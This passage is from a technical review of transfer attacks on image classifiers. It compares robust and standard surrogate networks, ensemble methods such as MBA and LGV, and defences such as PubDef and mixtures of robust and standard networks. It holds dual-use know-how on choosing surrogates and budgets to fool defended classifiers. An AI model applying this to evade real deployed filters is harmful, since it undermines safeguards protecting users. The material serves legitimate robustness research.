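The targets also differ in how strongly they were trained. The eight targets of Awad and colleagues average 16.0% accuracy under 20 steps of white-box PGD at 4/255, while Swin-L keeps 59.6% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Weak training would explain why even standard surrogates overturned a quarter of the eight targets' correct predictions, while PGD from a standard surrogate had no net effect on the network of Zhao and colleagues. The attack budget of 16/255 is eight times the training budget in one case and twice in the other.

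Training strength probably matters less than the attack budget. ResNet-18 is not much more robust at 4/255 than the eight targets, but attacks crafted on the robust surrogate change only 14% of its labels. This comparison mixes different attacks and measures of success, so it isn't conclusive.

Low clean accuracy can't explain the advantage of robust surrogates in the results of Awad and colleagues. Their robust targets misclassify 35.7% of clean images, which makes the 13.2% figure look more dramatic. But both kinds of surrogate were used against the same targets, so clean error cancels out of the 35-point difference between them. It is also plausible that a less accurate network has more narrow-margin predictions that are easy to overturn, but neither study tests this.

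Similar training may also matter, because networks trained alike might share more weaknesses. Awad and colleagues trained their surrogates and targets in nearly the same way, with the same budget, whereas Djilani and colleagues took theirs from different research groups. No experiment has separated the effect of similar training from the other differences between the two studies.

The evidence for standard targets is more direct. With an attack budget of 16/255, Zhao and colleagues found that their slightly robust surrogate beat the standard one by 19.5 points on DenseNet-121, while the strongly robust one did slightly worse. At 8/255, the strongly robust surrogate scored 22.7%, compared with 53.9% for the standard one. Training a surrogate to be strongly robust and using a small attack budget thus both make its attacks less effective against a standard target, and Djilani and colleagues'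 experiment combines the two.

However, "slightly robust" is too simple a label for the surrogates of Awad and colleagues, because an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ size of about 3, thirty times the budget that worked best for Springer and colleagues. Training at 2/255 may already be past the best point for standard targets, which would be consistent with the small gain.

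A direct test would be to attack both sets of targets with both sets of surrogates at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Awad and colleagues have released their models and RobustBench's are public, so this would need no new training.

### What the attacker has to guess

The best surrogate depends on whether the target has a defence, which a strict transfer attacker can't check. Suppose the attacker believes with probability $q$ that the target is like the adversarially trained ResNet-18, and otherwise that it is like the standard ResNet-50. With MI-FGSM at 4/255, the expected success rates are

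$$\text{standard surrogate: } 51.6(1-q) + 1.0\,q \qquad\qquad \text{robust surrogate: } 16.0(1-q) + 12.4\,q$$

The robust surrogate is the better choice only if $q$ is above about 76%, or above 81% if the defended target is Swin-L. An attacker who is unsure whether the target is defended should therefore use the standard surrogate, even though the attack will almost certainly fail against a robust target.

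At 16/255, the figures of Zhao and colleagues support different advice. If the target is either DenseNet-121 or the PGD-trained network, the slightly robust surrogate beats plain PGD on the standard surrogate against both. That leaves a choice between slight and strong robustness, and strong robustness is better once $q$ exceeds about 37%. If the undefended target is the vision transformer, the strongly robust surrogate is better against both possible targets. The attacker would thus benefit from knowing the target's architecture too, or could combine several surrogates to avoid choosing one.

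### Do published robust models help attackers?

Using a published robust model as the surrogate helps against robust targets, and anyone can download one from RobustBench. A RobustBench surrogate raised success on Swin-L more than fifteenfold for MI-FGSM and Ghost, and by less for the other attacks. Djilani and colleagues found that none of the developers of the top 20 defences on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard had examined whether their design might aid transfer attacks. Awad and colleagues want evaluations to measure both how well a model resists attacks and how well attacks built on it transfer.

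Measuring this would be useful, but withholding the weights would probably achieve little. Attackers can train their own robust surrogates, and the four surrogate architectures Awad and colleagues used are small. Slightly robust networks also help in attacks on standard targets, and a rule covering only highly ranked defences would miss those networks.

Awad and colleagues also warn that widespread adversarial training could make classifiers more vulnerable as a group, and their results give this some support. Their adversarially trained targets kept 13.2% accuracy under attacks from robust surrogates, compared with 26.6% for standard targets. Adversarial training at 2/255 therefore made a target more vulnerable to an attacker who knows to use a robust surrogate and has a perturbation budget of 16/255.

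The results at 4/255 show the opposite. Even if the attacker chooses the better of the two WideResNet surrogates each time, MI-FGSM changes 51.6% of the standard ResNet-50's labels and only 12.4% of the adversarially trained ResNet-18's. Zhao and colleagues also found that with a strongly robust surrogate at 16/255, the PGD-trained network kept about half of its correct predictions, while DenseNet-121 kept only 22%. The warning therefore applies best to lightly trained networks that face perturbations far larger than those they were trained on.

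## Using several surrogates, and defences trained against them

An attacker who doesn't know which surrogate best resembles the target can build one image that fools several of them. This greatly improves transfer to undefended networks, but it helps little against an adversarially trained network if all the surrogates had ordinary training. Defenders can also download the public networks that attackers use as surrogates and train a target on attacks built with them.

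### Averaging over models

If poor transfer is a form of overfitting, the surrogates are the attacker's training data, and a single surrogate is a sample of one.

The gradient calculation for averaged copies of an image shows what extra networks add. Split the gradient of surrogate $m$ into $\hat g_m = s + b_m + n$. Standard networks share $s$, the quirk $b_m$ of network $m$ stays the same for every copy of the image, and $n$ varies from copy to copy. If the quirks are independent of each other and perpendicular to the target's gradient $g$, averaging $N$ copies on each of $M$ networks gives

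$$\cos(\bar g, g) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \|b\|_2^2/M + \|n\|_2^2/(MN)}}$$

where $\bar g$ is the averaged gradient and $c$ is again the cosine between $s$ and $g$. If $b$ has length 2, no number of copies can take one network beyond 45% of $c$, while four networks can reach 71%.

The attacker can average the networks' losses or their logits. With weights $w_m$ that add up to 1, loss averaging maximises

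$$\sum_m w_m\, L(\theta_m, x^{adv}, y) = -\sum_m w_m \log p_m(y \mid x^{adv})$$

and logit averaging maximises

$$-\log\, \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_m w_m\, z_m(x^{adv})\Big)_y$$

According to Wang and colleagues, the earliest ensemble attack averaged the predicted probabilities, and the paper that introduced momentum added the other two methods.

Whether the attack averages losses, logits or probabilities affects which network it concentrates on. Suppose there are two classes and two equally weighted networks. One still gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and the attack has already cut the other's to 1%. Loss averaging then pushes about ten times as hard on the logits of the network it has already fooled. Logit averaging pushes equally on both, and probability averaging pushes nine times as hard on the network it has not yet fooled. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) report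 in *PubDef* that all three have performed about equally well in their experience, although this example seems to favour probability averaging.

### Cheaper substitutes for separate models

Attacking ten networks takes ten gradients per step, and *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes this computation as a limit on the practical use of ensembles. There may also be few trained networks to download for an unusual dataset. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (2025) therefore uses copies of one network saved during training. Several other attacks make many surrogates out of one.

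Ghost applies its random rescaling inside the surrogate's residual blocks. A block adds the output of its layers, $F(z)$, to its input $z$, and Ghost replaces $z + F(z)$ with $\lambda z + F(z)$, where $\lambda$ is a random number near 1. Ghost can also apply dropout, which sets some of the network's internal values to zero. Neither change requires any training.

LGV (large geometric vicinity) trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, so that its weights keep moving, and saves copies of it along the way. It then attacks these copies one after another in random order.

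MBA (More Bayesian Attack) starts from the fact that many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. A Bayesian posterior $q(\theta)$ assigns a probability to each setting. MBA approximates the posterior with one fine-tuning run, samples $K$ networks from it, and maximises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta_k, x+\delta, y), \qquad \theta_k \sim q(\theta)$$

*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) combines the two approaches by adding randomness to each of several surrogates. It chooses the amount by testing how well the attack transfers to the other surrogates.

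### Ensembles against the adversarially trained target

The table gives success rates in percent from Wang and colleagues at 16/255. Visformer is one of their undefended vision transformers, RS is randomised smoothing, and AT is the adversarially trained network. AdaEA, SVRE, SMER and CWA attack several networks, using adjusted weights or gradients instead of plain averaging.

| Attack | Visformer | HGD | RS | DiffPure | AT |
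|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI on one ResNet-50 | 26.2 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 13.3 | 40.6 |
| MI, average of four networks | 67.5 | 63.0 | 31.4 | 20.6 | 43.4 |
| AdaEA | 67.6 | 66.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 | 43.5 |
| SVRE | 68.1 | 58.6 | 31.1 | 17.4 | 43.8 |
| SMER | 67.7 | 62.0 | 30.6 | 17.4 | 43.0 |
| CWA | 49.3 | 42.7 | 30.7 | 16.9 | 43.9 |
| Ghost | 41.5 | 26.3 | 28.6 | 14.5 | 41.6 |
| LGV | 58.8 | 58.2 | 32.7 | 18.0 | 44.6 |
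| MBA | 87.3 | 90.8 | 36.7 | 24.8 | 48.6 |

Averaging four standard networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) adds 45 points on the purifier HGD but only 2.8 on AT. MBA adds 8.0 points on AT, the best result in the table, but PGN reaches 49.0% from one ordinary ResNet-50.

Ghost, LGV and MBA probably started from the ResNet-50 alone, although the benchmark lists them as attacks on all four networks too. That listing is doubtful because Ghost fools VGG-16 on only 77.4% of images and Inception-v3 on 51.6%, while plain averaging fools both at least 99.5% of the time. If the three attacks did use only the ResNet-50, sampling variants of one network did more against AT than adding three different architectures.

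Wang and colleagues conclude that equal weights are suboptimal and that adaptive methods do better. Their own results hardly support this. Averaged over all 13 networks, plain averaging scores 66.8%, AdaEA 67.1%, and the other three adaptive attacks less than plain averaging. (These averages are also inflated, since they include the four surrogates.)

Djilani and colleagues found that, with perturbations of up to 4/255, Ghost changed between 1.2% and 1.7% of labels on three adversarially trained ResNets, about the same as plain MI.

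Outside adversarial training, one surrogate can outperform an ensemble. Li et al. (2025), in *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, attack a single network while perturbing its weights and internal features. They report a success rate 19.1 points above that of the best earlier method, in a comparison that included ensembles. The variety of gradients evidently matters more than the number of separately trained networks.

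### Why more standard surrogates add little

Adding more standard networks doesn't change $c$, just as averaging more copies doesn't, so the cosine between the ensemble's gradient and a robust target's gradient can't exceed $c$ even with a thousand networks. Yao, Zhang and colleagues split the error of a transferred ensemble attack into vulnerability, diversity and a constant in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. Four standard architectures may be diverse in many ways, but all four learned from clean images and could rely on the fragile features that a robust target ignores.

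Results from BASES suggest that reweighting an ensemble helps little. BASES attacks a weighted ensemble, queries the target with the resulting image, and adjusts the weights based on the response. Because of these queries, its scores are not pure transfer results and probably overstate how well the ensemble transfers. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues at 4/255, BASES used ten standard surrogates, while LGV used one and made no queries.

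| Target | BASES, ten surrogates with queries | LGV, one surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81.1 | 90.1 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Robust Swin-L | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Doubling the number of queries raised BASES's success rate only from 13.8% to 14.1% on the adversarially trained ResNet-50, in a test that appears to use a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attacker can use feedback from the queries to decide which surrogate to favour, but the attack still can't draw on features that none of the surrogates uses.

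Replacing the standard surrogates with robust ones raised BASES's success rate on Swin-L from 1.3% to 12.6%, but lowered it on the standard ResNet-50 from 81.1% to 17.9%. Some of the gain on Swin-L may come from its similarity to one of the robust surrogates, a smaller Swin trained by the same research group.

Adding one robust network to a standard ensemble may not be enough, because standard networks have longer gradients. In an invented example, three standard surrogates have gradients of length 10 that all point the same way, and a robust surrogate has a gradient of length 1 at right angles to them. The average of all four has a cosine of only 0.03 with the robust gradient. Rescaling each gradient to the same length before averaging raises it to 0.32. An attacker who mixes the two kinds of surrogate should therefore check whether the standard gradients dominate the average.

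### Surrogate choice and the value of queries

In *TransferBench*, Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested ensemble attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They argue that earlier evaluations were too optimistic because they used convenient surrogates, left out robust targets and did not test whether querying was necessary. Most of the published attacks they cover use three or four surrogates, while BASES was designed for as many as 20.

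Their main finding is that success depends mostly on which surrogates the attacker has. Attacks transferred well when the surrogates came from the same family of architectures as the target, and much worse when they came from other families. Brau and colleagues conclude that similarity between the models explains most of the gains in this field, more than the design of the algorithm does. An earlier paper, *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024), had also found that success drops sharply when attacks built on an ensemble of convolutional networks are used against vision transformers. In the formula, the quirk $b_m$ of a surrogate from the target's family partly points along the target's gradient, so it helps the attack instead of adding noise.

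The attacks in the benchmark use the target's outputs to refine their ensembles, and this refinement never beat a simple average of the surrogates. An attacker who kept the ensemble weights fixed and queried the target only to check whether an image had worked did better. Part of the apparent benefit of queries may therefore come from having several attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 65% of the time, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. A comparison with strict transfer attacks should give both kinds of attack the same number of attempts.

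The published attacks did worse than the simple baselines in every scenario, and Brau and colleagues call attacking robust models an open problem. That fits the results for BASES.

### Training a target on public attacks

PubDef, the defence by Sitawarin and colleagues, is designed to stop an attacker who can download any public model for the task and run known attack algorithms on it, but can't train a network or query the target many times. The defender keeps the weights secret and uses other measures to block queries.

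Sitawarin and colleagues treat defending against transfer attacks as a game. The attacker picks a public model and an attack algorithm, and the defender tries to classify the resulting images as accurately as possible. In the simplest version, the defender trains a separate network against each possible attack and picks one of these networks at random to classify each image.

Suppose there are two attacks and two defending networks, and each network keeps 95% accuracy on the attack it trained against and 50% on the other. A defender who always uses the same network gets 50%, because the attacker picks the other attack. Choosing between the networks at random with equal probability gives an average of 72.5% whatever the attacker does. With four public models and PGD as the only attack algorithm, the defender got 73.0% accuracy when both players used their best random strategies.

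A single network trained against all four attacks did much better, with 90.4% to 96.3% accuracy depending on the attack. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(\theta, x_i^{adv}, y)\Big]$$

where $x_i^{adv}$ is the image from attack $i$ and $\pi_i$ is that attack's weight. There is no known efficient way to find the equilibrium of this version of the game, so the defence relies on approximations. Picking one attack at random for each training step works about as well as anything.

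The attacked images don't depend on $\theta$, so the defender can make them once and reuse them. In Sitawarin and colleagues' example, training this way takes about half as long as ordinary adversarial training. Ensemble adversarial training also used fixed networks to make attacked images, but PubDef uses an iterated attack and includes robust networks among its sources.

### How PubDef chooses its sources

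In PubDef, the defender sorts public models into four groups by training method: ordinary training, adversarial training under $\ell_\infty$, adversarial training under $\ell_2$, and training to resist corruptions such as blur. One model from each group is enough. The defender starts with any ordinarily trained model and the most robust model from each of the other groups, then checks attacks from every other public model and swaps in a model if its attacks expose a weakness. For ImageNet there were too few public $\ell_2$ models, so PubDef used three sources. Zhao and colleagues describe PubDef as trained on 24 public models, but 24 is the number used to test it.

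Variety in how the source models were trained matters more than how many there are. Leaving out the corruption-trained source lowered accuracy under attack by about 32 points, and leaving out the $\ell_2$ source lowered it by about 29. Using all 24 models as sources raised it by only about one point and lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point.

### PubDef at 4/255

On ImageNet, Sitawarin and colleagues tested a PubDef-trained ResNet-50 against 264 attacks, pairing each of 11 algorithms with each of the 24 public models. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column shows accuracy under the most damaging attack.

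| Network | Clean images | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Best adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 |

(The paper's text gives 62.3% for the last figure.) PubDef lowers clean accuracy by less than two points, compared with more than 17 for adversarial training. It also holds up fairly well against unfamiliar attacks, since its accuracy on the attacks used in training was 70.6%.

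The comparison with adversarial training probably favours PubDef too much. The strongest transfer attack overturned at least 43% of the adversarially trained network's correct predictions. Djilani and colleagues measured a 43.8% success rate for AutoAttack, with full access to the weights, on what appears to be the same network. It would be surprising for an attack made on other networks to do almost as well. The most likely explanation is that the 24 public models included this network or a near copy, since half of them came from RobustBench. If so, the test is fair for someone who deploys a downloaded robust network, but not for someone who trains one privately.

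Ensembles didn't help the attacker here either. On CIFAR-10, PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy against the best attack from any of three ensembles, each with one model from every group, and 88.6% against the best attack from a single source model.

PubDef gives no protection once the weights leak, because white-box PGD reduces its accuracy to zero. It is also weak against query-based attacks. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries of the Square attack cut its accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for an adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to each query raised its accuracy under attack to 79.8%, slightly above adversarial training with the same noise, but lowered its clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can train a private surrogate may also get around the defence.

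### PubDef at 16/255

Zhao and colleagues tested PubDef with a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times that of its original ImageNet tests. The table gives attack success rates in percent. GAPF trains a generator to disrupt a surrogate's middle layer, and RFA here uses a strongly robust surrogate.

| Attack | Undefended DenseNet-121 | PubDef | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 4.6 | 22.2 |
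| PGD | 79.6 | 48.7 | 22.1 |
| DI | 99.0 | 85.5 | 22.9 |
| RFA | 77.7 | 62.7 | 62.0 |
| GAPF | 99.6 | 99.3 | 23.4 |

At this budget, PubDef behaves much more like the undefended network than like the adversarially trained one. Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with the original ones. PubDef learned to classify images with particular kinds of perturbation at a particular size, and its training objective does not require it to handle changes four times as large.

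GAPF also differs from the 11 algorithms in the original tests because it trains a generator instead of computing gradients for each image. But PGD, which PubDef trained against, still has a net effect of 44 points, so the larger budget must account for much of the damage. Running GAPF at 4/255 would show how much the unfamiliar type of perturbation adds.

The attacks on the adversarially trained network also use a larger perturbation budget than it was trained on, though only twice as large, and the network stays accurate against all the attacks in the table except RFA. A defender who expects large perturbations would be better off with adversarial training, despite its error on clean images.

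### Targets that mix a robust and a standard network

Another way to keep clean accuracy is to run a robust and a standard network side by side and combine their outputs. In a simplified form, the mixture gives each label the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \alpha\, p_{\text{rob}}(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{std}}(y \mid x)$$

Defences of this kind include the blended network whose standard component was suspected of making it vulnerable to transfer attacks, though that network combines a Swin-L and a ConvNeXt with a nonlinear rule. It ranks second on RobustBench, but Djilani and colleagues found that it does worse than plain adversarially trained ResNets against the MI, DI and Ghost attacks.

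For example, let $\alpha = 0.7$, and suppose the robust network assigns 59% probability to the correct label and 21% to the most likely wrong label. A transferred perturbation barely changes these probabilities, but it changes the standard network's to 2% and 96%. The mixture then assigns 41.9% to the correct label and 43.5% to the wrong one, so the attack succeeds without fooling the robust network. If the robust network had assigned 90% to the correct label, the mixture would have kept that label.

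AutoAttack scores barely reflect this weakness. An attacker with full access can almost always fool the standard component, so the mixture's white-box score depends mainly on how well the robust component resists attack. A transfer attacker usually can't fool the robust component at all, so fooling the standard one may be the only option.
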